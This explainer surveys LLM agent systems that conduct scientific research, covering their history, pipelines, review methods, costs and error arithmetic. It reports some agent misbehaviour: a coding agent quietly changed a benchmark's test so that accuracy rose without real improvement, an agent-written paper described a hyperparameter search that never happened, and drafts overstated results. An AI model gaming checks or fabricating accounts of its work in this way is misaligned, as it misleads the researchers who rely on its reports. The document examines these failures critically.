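# The "AI Lab": Scientific Research by AI Agents Working Toward a Human's Goal

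## The proposal and where it came from

In an AI lab, a person states a research goal and software agents built on large language models do the research. The agents search the literature, form hypotheses, run simulations or analyse data, and write up the results. Stanford University (2025) used the phrase for a team of agents that James Zou, a professor there, assigned to find a better way to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Other writers call much the same thing an "AI scientist" or "co-scientist". Most existing systems are software only.

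One such system is Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes runs in which a scientist supplies an objective and a dataset and receives three or four written reports after at most 12 hours. In one run, the data came from neuroscientists who had switched on a group of neurons that lowers body temperature in mice. The cooled mice suffered smaller brain injuries. The neuroscientists had measured the small molecules in the brains of cooled mice, of mice with the same neurons switched on but kept warm, and of untreated controls. The objective was to find the chemical changes that might explain the smaller injuries.

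Kosmos checked the data, compared the groups and found the largest changes in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw ingredients had decreased while the finished products had increased, which suggests the cells were recycling old material. Kosmos found papers describing such recycling as an energy-saving response to cold and low oxygen. It then tested a rival explanation, that the brain was making nucleotides from scratch, and found no correlation to support it. Kosmos linked every statement in its report to a paper or to the code behind it.

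The neuroscientists had reached the same conclusion in work they had not yet published. The two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the chemical changes, but both started from the same measurements, so their agreement on the explanation is more telling. One step went too far. The data recorded chemical levels at a single moment, which can't show how fast a pathway is running, so the rival explanation remained open. Besides supplying a sentence, people had chosen the question, done the experiment on the mice and collected data that could answer it.

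### Models, agents and harnesses

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In research systems it is nearly always a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. An LLM by itself can describe an analysis but can't run it.

An agent is a foundation model working in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, which are programs it can call to search the web, run code, query a database or sometimes operate a laboratory instrument. It writes a request to use a tool, other software runs the tool, and the output goes back to the model as new text. The model reads the output and chooses the next action, repeating the process until it judges the task done.

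The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It holds the instructions, runs the tools, and gives the agent its memory and workspace. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an agent named Faraday, which can run commands and read, write, list and search files. Faraday must plan the experiments and interpret the results, but it is not allowed to write code. It must hand that work to a separate coding agent, along with any context that agent needs, such as which processors are available.

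A pipeline is the chain of research stages that one or more agents carry out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven stages for machine learning: generate ideas, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, acquire data, run the experiment, interpret the results and write the report. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count an LLM pipeline as autonomous only if the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage.

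### Four claims in one

The proposal sounds like a single idea, but it contains four claims:

1. Agents can carry out each stage of research.
2. Agents can join the stages, so that the output of one is a sound basis for the next.
3. Agents can do this reliably enough for other people to use the results.
4. Agents need a person only to set the goal.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Kosmos shows that a system can be competent at the individual stages and still do worse at combining them. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature. For statements that combined the two into an interpretation, the figure was 57.9%. The percentages imply that this was 11 of 19 statements, so the last figure is rough. Scientific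 conclusions are usually interpretations, so the drop matters more than the overall average of 79.4% suggests.

A system can also finish a run without producing something that others can rely on. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that code was available for 83%, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Outsiders can see that most of these systems produce papers, but for most of them they can't retrace how a particular result came about.

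The claim that a person need only set the goal is harder to test, because human input enters at so many points. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that in earlier demonstrations people chose the research area and picked which outputs to show. He let the AI choose the question and reported all five runs of the frozen system, each of which produced a revised paper with no research input from humans. AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop. Reviewers who read only the paper can't tell whether the work behind it was sound, so the study is better evidence that the system can work independently than that its work is reliable. In 13 earlier development runs, the prompt described the research area in only a sentence or two, yet the questions the AI proposed tended to change a great deal when Fujimura reworded that description.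 A person who sets only the goal may therefore still contribute substantially to the research.

### From DENDRAL to The AI Scientist

Computer scientists were trying to automate discovery long before LLMs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. Its extension, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting such data. BACON, by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, rediscovered scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for ratios and products that stayed constant. Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO generated new concepts and conjectures. These programs automated parts of scientific reasoning, but they did not perform experiments.

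King and his colleagues built Adam, a "robot scientist", in the 2000s to work out the functions of genes in baker's yeast. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis, and then repeated the cycle. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. He is describing his own machine, but Ding and colleagues give it the same credit. They add that Adam recorded its hypotheses and the source of each result in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit a claim afterwards, which is not true of many later LLM systems.

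Adam's independence had narrow limits. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that people had engineered its model of the organism, its experimental methods, its range of possible hypotheses and its hardware in advance. Its successor, Eve, turned to early-stage drug discovery and focused more on choosing the next experiment efficiently. King traces today's self-driving laboratories back to Eve. In these laboratories, software picks and runs physical experiments within a fixed domain.

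LLMs widened the range of tasks a machine could attempt, because a model that reads ordinary language and writes code doesn't need a hand-built representation of each field. Two chemistry agents showed this in 2023. Coscientist could plan a chemical task and carry it out with four commands. A Curtin University summary lists them as searching the web, reading the equipment documentation, running Python code, and running an experiment on laboratory hardware over the internet. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools designed by experts. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) credits it with work ranging from planning syntheses to guiding the discovery of new chromophores, the light-absorbing parts of molecules. ChemCrow's developers also found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when they used it to grade the results, according to Ding and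 colleagues. The field has had this problem ever since.

End-to-end systems arrived in 2024 with The AI Scientist, which turned an idea into a finished machine-learning paper and then used another model to review it. Kosmos and many others followed.

No one person came up with the proposal. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observe that the ambition is several decades older than modern AI. In 2021 Hiroaki Kitano set out the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050. Shiro Takagi discussed a general artificial researcher in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023). A month earlier the US defence research agency DARPA had asked industry for ideas for an "autonomous scientist", according to Washington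 Technology's *Inside DARPA’s search for an 'autonomous scientist' to support its researchers* (2023). Alvaro Velasquez, who ran the programme, wanted to repeat in science the success of automatic code generation. DARPA officials stressed that the tool would help researchers, not replace them, and the proposal's supporters still disagree about that limit.

### An assistant, a replacement or a robot

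Many developers want an AI assistant that helps scientists pursue their own ideas. The best-known early example is *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a framework from Johns Hopkins University and the chipmaker AMD. Its developers hoped to free researchers from low-level coding and writing so that they could spend more effort on ideas. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) have the same ambition for *pAI/MSc*. With the AI systems of the time, they often needed around a thousand prompts to turn a strong idea into a solid paper in machine-learning theory, if it worked at all. They want to do this with at most ten human interventions, and they explicitly leave the hypothesis to the human.

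Developers usually distinguish between an autonomous mode, in which the agents receive no human input after the goal, and a co-pilot mode, in which a person comments and makes decisions between stages. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) argue for co-pilot mode in *DiscoveryAgent*. They object that end-to-end systems involve the scientist only at the start and finish, not in the middle, where early results change which questions are worth asking. In their system, the scientist can select, edit or replace the hypothesis before each new round, and the agents do the work within the round. On a task of predicting the effects of protein mutations, the version steered by an expert outperformed an autonomous run of the same system. This is a single comparison, but few demonstrations compare the two modes directly.

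Others want full automation. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by the developers of The AI Scientist, describes a mode in which the system starts with much less guidance than a human-written code template would give it. Gusev and Bernal Neira go further than most. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, which could be as wide as a whole field, along with papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science.

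The two researchers had previously built tools that kept a person closely involved, and they concluded that their own involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. This seems to contradict Queen and colleagues, though the comparison is loose. The researchers say none of their earlier tools got far enough to be judged. They found no major scientific error in the part of the new output they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. Their experiment best supports the claim that agents can connect the stages with very little help. What it shows about reliability depends on the full review.

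Some developers of end-to-end systems are less confident. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which presents the successor to The AI Scientist, attributes two weaknesses to fully autonomous agents: they stay close to familiar ideas, and they pursue small improvements instead of better but more distant ones. The successor can therefore run as a co-scientist as well as end to end.

A third group wants to join agents to robots, since computing cannot replace experiments in much of science. In *Position*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose an "Intelligent Science Laboratory" with three layers: foundation models for scientific reasoning, agents that turn hypotheses into workable plans, and robots that carry out the plans and return the measurements. In *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine a general-purpose version that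 could work across disciplines and in environments too extreme for people. They also expect robots to make science easier to reproduce, because a machine can record every step it takes. These are still mostly plans. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) finds research agents promising in purely computational work but concludes that nobody has yet integrated them smoothly with laboratory equipment at scale.

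King proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system links several tasks, but humans intervene repeatedly. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments within a question that humans have set. The full proposal corresponds to level 4, where humans set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points, and the system formulates the smaller questions itself. At level 5, the system also decides which problems matter. King warns against reading the scale as a measure of quality, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

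### The case against autonomy

Bisht and colleagues accept that agents are already useful as co-scientists, but they object to calling them autonomous, and they limit this objection to the natural sciences. A proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical argument within seconds, whereas a new material may take months to synthesise, and the result still needs interpreting. They name four obstacles, using the search for better solid battery electrolytes as their running example.

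One is the choice of problem. AI works best on goals that someone can express as a number, so researchers drift towards such goals. A system set to maximise how well an electrolyte conducts ions will not account for whether a factory could make it. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics across science shrank by 4.63%.

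Training data are another obstacle. Journals rarely print failed experiments or the practical knowledge that laboratory workers pick up by hand, so a model trained on published papers misses most of this information. In one study that Bisht and colleagues describe, a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did. This shows that the missing knowledge is valuable and that a machine can learn it if laboratories write it down.

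They also argue that the later stages of training, which push models towards answers people prefer, narrow the range of ideas. In their experiment, 12 leading models from four providers produced hypotheses that converged in meaning. Asking several agents to debate would not help much if they all draw on the same narrow range. They also object that most scientific benchmarks score a single prediction and include no feedback from physical experiments, so a high score is little evidence that a model can carry out a long investigation.

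Gusev and Bernal Neira generally answer such arguments by saying that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. They point out that The AI Scientist needed a human-written template for each experiment in 2024 and no longer needed one in 2025. This is a good answer to arguments based on test scores, but a weaker one to Bisht and colleagues, who say that the problem comes from how developers train and use the models, and that more scale and better harnesses won't remove it. The swarm runs don't settle the matter either, since they produced results only in theoretical or computational fields. The disagreement is largely about whether better models will learn to choose problems and abandon failing ideas without physical feedback, which is still an open question.

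Views differ less about the present. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution while people continue to frame problems, exercise critical judgment and remain accountable. King, an enthusiast, writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

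Seven kinds of evidence bear on the four claims, and it is easy to ask too much of any one of them.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability arguments | Given an error rate for each step and each check, how often does a long run end correctly? | The real error rates |
| Tests with a score or a known answer | How often does an agent match or beat a result that people already have? | Performance on questions nobody has answered |
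| Open questions judged by the scientists who posed them | Do experts find the results sound and useful? | Errors that the experts also miss |
| Audits of papers against code and data | Does the paper describe the work the agents did? | Whether the work was worth doing |
| Peer review | Does the paper meet the standard reviewers apply to human work? | Whether the claims are true |
| Laboratory confirmation or proof | Does this particular finding hold? | How many failed findings came before it |
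| Records of everyday use | What do scientists hand over to agents, and what do they keep? | Whether the results were right |

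## How a research pipeline of agents works

Each stage of a research pipeline works from the files that earlier stages produced. In one run, The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI of Tokyo built with university researchers, studied shortcuts in image classifiers. If most of the threes in a set of handwritten digits are red, a neural network can learn to recognise a three by its colour, and it will fail when the colours change. The run tested whether holding back the features a network learns fastest would make it rely less on such shortcuts.

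*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* divides The AI Scientist's work into four phases: generating ideas, running experiments and plotting the results, writing a paper, and reviewing it. The version that needs no human-written template uses different models for different tasks. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o examines the figures, and o4-mini reviews the paper. Stronger models have since replaced all four, but the mechanism does not depend on these particular models.

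### Searching the literature

An agent can't read every paper in a field, so it starts with retrieval. It sends a query to a database such as Semantic Scholar, which returns the papers that match best. The agent then reads the abstracts, keeps some of the papers and rewrites the query. In *Agent Laboratory*, the PhD agent can fetch summaries of the top 20 papers for a query, fetch the full text of a paper, or add a paper to its review. It stops when the review holds a set number of papers. Later stages mostly work from this review, so if the agent misses a paper here, it probably won't find it later.

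This was Agent Laboratory's least reliable stage. It succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, depending on the model, while most other stages succeeded every time. The model often kept requesting summaries until it ran out of steps.

Thorough searching is also expensive. In tests for *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, the most persistent agents running on GPT-4.1 and o3 made 14 to 20 tool calls per query. They carried a growing body of text from call to call and cost about eight times as much as an agent that searched a few times and scored each paper in a separate short call. With the newer Claude Fable 5.1, every type of agent cost more than a dollar per query.

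The search also has to establish whether an idea is new. The AI Scientist runs up to ten rounds of queries on each idea and discards any idea that closely resembles existing work. This works only if the queries find the relevant papers. Researchers often call shortcuts "spurious correlations", so an agent that searched for only one of the two terms could mistake an old idea for a new one. *The Agentic Scientist* describes a system with no separate literature search at the idea stage, though its coding agents often consult the web.

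Each citation must be checked to confirm that the cited work exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. A database lookup can confirm that the work exists, but checking whether it supports the sentence requires reading it. The AI Scientist compares its draft with search results over as many as 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each citation, but it still produces inaccurate ones. When researchers checked a manuscript from a development version of The Agentic Scientist by hand, they removed several citations that didn't support the claims beside them. They also had to add the studied method's original source, which survives only on an archived web page.

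### Generating and ranking hypotheses

The next stage takes the goal and the papers and returns a hypothesis. The AI Scientist keeps an archive of ideas and extends it by varying earlier ones. Each entry has a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and a plan to test it. In the version that starts from a template, the model also scores each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. These scores are hard to compare because the scale has no fixed standard.

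Google's Co-Scientist compares ideas in pairs instead. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, it takes a research goal and returns hypotheses and experimental protocols, and leaves the experiments to scientists. A supervisor agent assigns tasks to six kinds of specialised agent:

- Generation proposes hypotheses.
- Reflection criticises them, using web search.
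- Ranking compares them in simulated scientific debates.
- Evolution refines them.
- Proximity judges how closely they are related.
- Meta-review writes an overall analysis.

The debates form a tournament, and the results feed back into the next hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a measure best known from chess. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) describes the advantage: a judge only has to compare two items and never has to give an absolute score. In the standard form, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

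E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Suppose A has 1200 points and B has 1400, so that E is 0.24. If K is 32, a win gives A about 24 points and a loss costs it about 8. Surprising results move the ratings more than expected ones do.

Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run were rated higher than earlier ones. But a language model judges the matches, so the rise shows that the system got better at producing hypotheses that its own judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating is not based on independent ground truth. They also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only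 slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Better evidence comes from laboratory tests, which supported some of its hypotheses.

In tests that removed or changed individual parts, letting the Reflection agent search the web stopped the system from producing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. The debate format made the rankings better and less dependent on which hypothesis came first.

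A plausible hypothesis may be impossible to test with the available data. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a pipeline for empirical economics, addresses this by examining the data before proposing any questions. One agent lists the variables in a dataset, another records missing values, distributions and correlations, and a third then proposes questions. For the China Health and Nutrition Survey, which has 285 variables and 57,203 observations, these initial checks showed that 23% of the observations lacked income data.

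Zhu and Wang compared this method with the same model given only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. Two researchers judged whether the necessary variables existed, whether the design suited the data and whether HLER's statistical methods could answer the question. The share of infeasible questions fell from 59% (48 of 82) to 13% (10 of 79), and the number that needed a missing variable fell from 20 to 4. This is a large improvement from a check that uses few resources. A feasible question can still be trivial, though, and a person chooses which question HLER pursues. Zhu and Wang also warn that testing dozens of questions on one dataset and reporting only the significant result is automated p-hacking. HLER therefore logs every question it proposes, including those nobody selects.

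The AI Scientist hit a similar data problem in its run on shortcuts, but only after the experiments had started. It had to rebalance the combinations of colour and digit so that none was empty.

### Planning the experiment

A hypothesis becomes testable once someone specifies the data, the method, the baseline and the measure of success. In Agent Laboratory, the PhD agent and a "postdoc" agent discuss these points until they agree, and then the postdoc agent submits a plan in words.

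The Agentic Scientist turns the plan into programs. Its task specification contains a starting program, an evaluation program that scores each new attempt, and a machine-readable description of what an attempt may change. Another program can test the best attempt at the end. For the shortcut problem, the starting program might train an ordinary classifier. The score might be the classifier's accuracy on digits whose colours no longer match the training set, and the final test would use images not used in the search.

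People can write this specification, or an agent can draft it from a short brief. A second agent then reviews the design, and the harness confirms that the programs run and that the two evaluations use separate data. These checks matter because every later step tries to raise the score, even if it measures the wrong thing. The drafting agent can handle simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space, but it may fail on larger ones. Researchers prepared the five tasks in the system's main evaluation by hand, so those runs started with much more detail than a short brief.

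Some plans also describe what to do when things go wrong. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SCION, whose plan lists the stages, the order in which they depend on one another, the files each should produce, the checkpoints and the fallbacks. These let the system retry a step, try another branch or ask a person for help.

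Agents don't always follow a written plan. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of complete research runs, gave agents instructions for seven stages and the conditions for entering each. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported at the end of its run that it had not strictly followed the rule to complete one claim at a time. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 ended its run after 18 minutes. Systems also narrowed the research when they wrote their own claims, so the benchmark's instructions now require a minimum number of claims.

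### Running experiments as a tree search

The template version of The AI Scientist carries out up to five experiments in order and tries to repair each failure up to four times. The version without a template uses a tree search. Each node of the tree is one version of the experiment, stored with its plan, code, measurements, figures and any error message. The search works as follows:

1. **Propose.** A model writes a plan for an experiment and the code to run it.
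2. **Run.** The system executes the code, with a limit of one hour. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and labels the node "buggy".
3. **Check the figures.** If the code runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images looks for missing legends or misleading axes. Any problem also makes the node buggy.
4. **Choose what to expand.** With a preset probability the system picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise GPT-4o picks the most promising working node, judging by its measurements, training behaviour and plots.
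5. **Expand.** The system creates a child node that repairs or improves its parent. It does this for several nodes at once.
6. **Repeat and prune.** The cycle continues until the stage ends. A model then selects the best node as the start of the next stage, and the system abandons the other branches.

The experiments go through four stages, each with its own tree. The first ends when a basic prototype works. In the second, the system tunes the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) until training is stable and the code has run on at least two datasets. The third carries out the main research agenda, and the fourth runs ablations, which remove or change one component to find out how much it contributes. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out.

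In the shortcut run, the root node built a coloured version of a standard set of handwritten digits. Other nodes fixed a crash, adjusted how strongly the method suppressed fast-learning features, and added photographs of faces and birds to test whether the effect held on other data. The ablations varied the length of the warm-up and the strength of the penalty. The system can also repeat an experiment with different random seeds and compute the mean and standard deviation of the results.

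The tree lets the system backtrack to an earlier node when a branch fails. The phases run in order, though, so the search can abandon a version of the code but doesn't go back and choose a different hypothesis. Larger trees produced papers with higher scores, although The AI Scientist's own automated reviewer gave those scores.

A node labeled non-buggy may still be wrong, because the label means only that the code ran and the figures looked acceptable. The AI Scientist paper lists incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures. In Agent Laboratory, some experiments produced 0% accuracy for every method, an obvious sign of a fault, and the agent used up its remaining steps without correcting it.

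### Analysis and writing

The analysis stage takes the saved measurements and returns an interpretation. In Agent Laboratory, two agents discuss the results until they agree on an interpretation that could contribute to a compelling paper. This stopping rule is risky because a compelling interpretation may be wrong.

The Agentic Scientist runs more experiments before it interprets anything. It takes the best program from the search and has an agent propose baselines and ablations, each changing one thing. A separate agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant or impractical, or that change too much at once. The system can repeat the comparisons with several random seeds. It then studies how the chosen program behaves without retraining or altering it, so the paper describes the same program that produced the results.

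The AI Scientist writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It then compiles the document, corrects formatting errors and checks that the captions match the figures. Agents can fabricate content at this stage. A paper that Agent Laboratory wrote with GPT-4o, on how image noise affects two kinds of network, described a hyperparameter search that never took place. It gave a range for the number of "reasoning steps", which makes no sense for an image classifier. The passage reads like the methods section of a different paper, which suggests that the model filled a gap with the kind of text that usually goes there.

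The Agentic Scientist guards against this with a map that links claims to the files behind them, and a program checks the links. In every round of revision, a separate audit agent compares the paper with a read-only copy of the evidence and flags mismatched numbers or overstated conclusions. The development version's manuscript contained the kind of overstatement such an agent must catch. It said that one method "significantly exceeds" another when the results were comparable, and the researchers changed this to "performs on par with".

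### Why a self-check can repeat the mistake

The final stage reviews the paper. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer writes five separate reviews with scores, and a further call to the model combines them into a decision. Its developers tested it on papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. On papers from 2025, which its training data couldn't have included, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers had scored the same when another conference sent some of its submissions to two committees.

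The Automated Reviewer and human committees have matching averages but make different errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, which makes it a weak filter against bad papers. The corresponding figure for human committees was 17%. The two figures come from different conferences, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is wide.

Those tests used papers written by people, and agents' papers may be harder to judge. Agent Laboratory's automated reviewers, adapted from an earlier version of the same system, gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while doctoral students gave the same papers 3.8.

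Such errors occur partly because the reviewer often sees only the paper. Suppose the code in the shortcut experiment accidentally gave the test digits the same colours as the training digits. Accuracy would be high, the figures would look normal and the paper would report the numbers correctly, so nothing in the text would reveal the mistake. A reviewer that could read the code might find it, but a reviewer using the same model that wrote the code might repeat the wrong assumption.

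In HLER, the same model writes the papers and scores them, a weakness Zhu and Wang acknowledge. The average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 over several revisions, with clarity improving by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The reviewer also asked for extra robustness checks in 10 of 12 runs, and HLER carried out the analyses it requested. Some of the improvement may therefore be real, but the scores aren't enough to tell how much.

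A check can also fail because it leaves out a requirement. In one experiment, The Agentic Scientist had to improve the program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with a coding agent called Pi, the system also changed the test. It let the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, while the baseline had one attempt. This raised the measured accuracy without improving the training. Neither the instructions nor the rubric required the test to stay fixed. The automatic checks passed these programs, and the researchers found the change only when they audited the runs by hand.

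A safer check draws on something the agent didn't produce, such as an evaluation program it can't edit, data it hasn't seen or a person who knows the field. The Agentic Scientist's developers also suggest using reviewers from several model families. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a manager agent that applies fixed thresholds to the scores external reviewer agents give on each criterion. The manager can't simply declare the work finished, although the scores still come from models.

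### A fixed sequence or a controller

Agent Laboratory passes the work through a fixed sequence of specialised agents. The PhD and postdoc agents plan, two engineering agents prepare the data and run the experiments, and a professor agent helps write the report. Three reviewer agents then comment, and the PhD agent either finishes or returns to an earlier stage. The sequence is easy to follow, and developers can measure the cost and success rate of each stage, but the system is rigid. Its writing tool allowed only two figures and a standard set of sections, and the system could not manage a whole code repository by itself.

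The Agentic Scientist instead uses a controller, which starts several workers and gives each a separate workspace. The workers are general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, that can edit files and run commands. Each worker repeats a two-part cycle. First, an ideation agent reads the results so far but is not allowed to run anything. It must write a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a plan, and a rubric for judging whether the experiment follows the plan. Then an execution agent writes and tests the code.

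Writing the rubric first makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results. In a study of ways to train networks without backpropagation, the standard training method, one rubric item banned hidden use of backpropagation, so a program that scored well by using it didn't count as progress.

The general design applies two tests. An attempt completes its assignment if it meets every item in the rubric. It becomes the worker's new best program if it runs correctly and beats the previous best score. A program can pass one test and fail the other, so a high score doesn't remove the need to examine what the program does.

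The developers varied parts of the system on the mathematics training task, with three runs for each setting:

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| One, two or four parallel workers | Two workers matched the best score of one in less than half the time. Four brought no further gain. |
| Shared or separate memory | Sharing sped up progress and narrowed the gap between workers. The final best scores did not differ significantly. |
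| The coding agent and its model | Pi with the model Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Code with Opus 4.7, faster and at 75% lower cost. Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol followed the instructions so strictly that it never tuned the hyperparameters after changing the algorithm. |

The table excludes the programs that changed the test. Some runs without shared memory had made the same change, so the problem wasn't limited to Pi.

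The developers suggest that extra workers may crowd around similar small improvements. Three runs per setting are too few to establish the best number of workers, but they show that adding more doesn't reliably improve results. Accuracy on a test set not used in the search rose from 47.8% with the starting program to 68.0% with the best final program. Most of the gain came from combining already published techniques.

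The comparison of coding agents changed the model and the harness together, but a larger set of 70 runs on five other tasks helps to separate their effects. Changing the model affected the scores an AI reviewer gave the papers more than changing the harness, which made little difference when the model stayed the same. The developers conclude that reliable autonomy depends on the orchestration as well as the model. Their comparisons support this for speed, but none of them tested the system without the rubric, so they can't show how much reliability the rubric adds.

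*EurekAgent* (2026) uses a simpler controller. In each round, one session proposes several hypotheses, separate sessions test them in parallel, and the harness ranks the valid results for the next round. The design prescribes little about how agents should do research and focuses on the environment they work in.

### Memory, shared files and logs

*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that an LLM does not remember earlier calls. The harness must therefore include whatever the model needs to know in each new input. A long project soon produces more text than is useful, including failed attempts, error messages and discarded plans. Zheng and colleagues argue that if all this stays in one session, neither the scientist nor the agent can separate the logic of the project from the noise.

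In SCION, the coordinator's main session holds only the goal, key decisions and approved summaries. Specialist agents work in their own sessions and return condensed results. This keeps the coordinator focused, but it means the coordinator has to rely on summaries. If a specialist reports that a method failed when the real cause was a bug, the coordinator may drop a good idea.

Pipelines share information in several ways. HLER keeps the output of every stage in one structured record. EurekAgent gives each new round a ranked history of earlier solutions. The Agentic Scientist's workers publish their conclusions at the end of each cycle, and the system can periodically archive and clear this memory so that old conclusions don't bias new work. The AI Scientist writes notes after each experiment, as in a laboratory journal. But *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026)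 points out that the version of that system with tree search carries nothing over to a later run, so it can't learn from mistakes it made in earlier runs.

An agent can use a memory summary to decide what to do next, but any number it publishes must be traceable to its source. When the Agentic Scientist writes, thekind of summary it keeps in memory may guide its interpretation, but it must take the numbers from the recorded outputs. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a harness that accepts a delivery only if it has the right experiment identity, input versions and source references, and contains every required output. Such checks can prevent a real number from being attributed to the wrong experiment, but they can't show that the scientific reasoning is sound.

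A useful log lets someone else retrace the work. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a simulation campaign in which agents searched for promising porous crystals. The workspace contained the list of candidates, the reasons for excluding some, the measurements from each evaluation, the structure of every crystal the software built, the monitoring logs and the plotting scripts. With these files, another scientist could check a single result without repeating the whole campaign.

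### Running costs

The reported costs mostly cover calls to models. They usually leave out the processors that run the experiments and the time of the people who check the results.

| System | Work | Cost of model use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One economics paper | $0.80–1.50 | 20–25 minutes |
| *Agent Laboratory*, with GPT-4o | One machine-learning paper | $2.33 | 19 minutes |
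| *Agent Laboratory*, with o1-preview | One machine-learning paper | $13.10 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| *La Agente Óptima* | One simulation campaign | $11.44 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira | Swarms working in five research areas | Over $15,000 at metered prices | First four weeks |

In January 2025, Agent Laboratory reported a model bill of $2.33 for a paper and put the original AI Scientist's cost at about $15. Writing the report took $1.73 of the $2.33, so the experiments accounted for only a small part. The later version of The AI Scientist takes from several hours to more than 15 hours per paper. The Agentic Scientist compares the costs of different coding agents but gives no total for a paper.

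Whether the agents or the computing account for most of the cost depends on the science. In the crystal campaign, 80 evaluations took about five minutes of computing, so nearly the whole cost came from the agents. Another campaign by the same system, on cobalt, needed almost five hours on a graphics processor, which made the agents' cost negligible by comparison.

The cost also depends on how a researcher pays. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent $800 a month on four subscriptions, but their first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices, according to a usage tracker. A laboratory without such subscriptions, or one whose provider changed the terms, could pay almost 20 times as much for the same work.

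## The arithmetic of errors, checks and false findings

Some limits on an AI lab can be calculated from probability alone, before anyone tests a real system. These calculations show which quantities matter most. The error rates used are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### How errors compound

Suppose a research run has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and an error in one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely. If the run succeeds only when every step is right, its probability of success is

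p^n

If a run has twelve steps that are each right 95% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.95^12, or about 0.54. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability of success rises to 0.99^12, or about 0.89.

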